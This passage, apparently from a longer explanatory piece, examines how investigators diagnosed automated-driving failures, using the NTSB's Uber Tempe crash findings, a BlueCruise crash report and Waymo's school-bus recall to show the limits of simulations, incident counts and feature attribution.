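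Investigators also had to establish what a person could have seen. The car's forward video shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, but they found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appears in the video. Four days after the crash, police re-created the scene at night with an officer in similar dark clothing holding a bicycle. A second officer, driving the same car slowly, could see the first from 637 feet away, which the car would have covered in almost ten seconds at 45 mph. The second officer knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed the woman later. A separate analysis found that nothing had blocked the operator's view during the last 5.6 seconds before impact.

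Video from inside the car showed that the operator looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and records from streaming services showed that a television program was playing on her account. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Simulations tested two other changes. Volvo had built automatic emergency braking into the car, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated this system with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its software from six months later, which began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Uber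 had changed several things in the software after the crash, including its treatment of earlier positions and its suppression of braking, so this simulation cannot show which change prevented the collision.

An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or the newer software might each have prevented the death. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Counterfactual tests alone could not have produced this division, because all three changes pass much the same test. The division also reflects a judgment about what people and companies should have done.

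The evidence about Uber came from documents and interviews. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using their phones. None of these facts was an input to the driving software, so no attribution method applied to that software could have identified them.

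The NTSB's factual account of the crash describes recorded data, site tests, simulations and company practices, but no feature attribution. This is only one report, so other investigators may have used feature attribution in other cases.

Investigators do not always have such complete records. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles. The investigators aligned laser scans of the damaged vehicles to work out how they had collided, and used a stand-in driver holding a phone to test the system that monitors the driver's attention. They found that important information about such crashes is inconsistent and often inaccessible because no federal rule requires cars to record data on partial automation.

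### A recall as a test of the diagnosis

In the fall of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed school buses stopped with their red lights flashing or stop arms extended. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of one such incident. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA reasoned that other incidents had probably already occurred.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behavior to two parts of the software that worked badly together. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

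Waymo deployed the new release widely in mid-September, and the first event it knows of took place on September 22. The timing fits the diagnosis but is weak evidence for it, because the school year had also recently begun and the cars were meeting more school buses. If the planner calculates how likely the car is to be blocking someone, a high attribution score for that value might have given the engineers a useful lead, but it would not have shown that the new prediction method was responsible. The recall report does not describe which tools the engineers used.

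Waymo's remedy was an update that stops its cars from prioritizing the need to clear the way over waiting for a school bus. Installing it on the whole fleet was an intervention that tested Waymo's diagnosis. If the diagnosis was right and the update worked as intended, the cars should have stopped driving past school buses for this reason.

The update reached all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, but reports of incidents continued. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. The agency states that most of the incidents reported during its first investigation occurred after the update was complete. It will assess the remedy and try to identify what caused the later incidents.

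These incidents do not by themselves refute Waymo's diagnosis, because a car can pass a school bus for more than one reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, in which a car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant to confirm whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This could have happened even if the update had worked perfectly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

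Comparing incident counts also requires knowing the length of each period. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the following 36 school weeks. Then 60% of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 60%. Changes in miles driven near schools, or in how carefully schools checked their bus cameras, would further complicate the comparison.

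A drop in incidents would not confirm the diagnosis. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*), but that period includes the summer vacation, and police do not cite every violation. The November update also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses, and those changes could explain any improvement.

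The cars' records could provide a better test of Waymo's diagnosis. If an updated car drove on because it again judged that it was blocking the bus, the diagnosis may have been correct but the remedy was incomplete. If updated cars continue to pass buses in the same circumstances without making that judgment, the diagnosis was wrong or explained only some of the incidents. Waymo could also rerun the original encounters in a simulator with only the priority rule changed, to separate the effect of that change from the effects of the others in the update.
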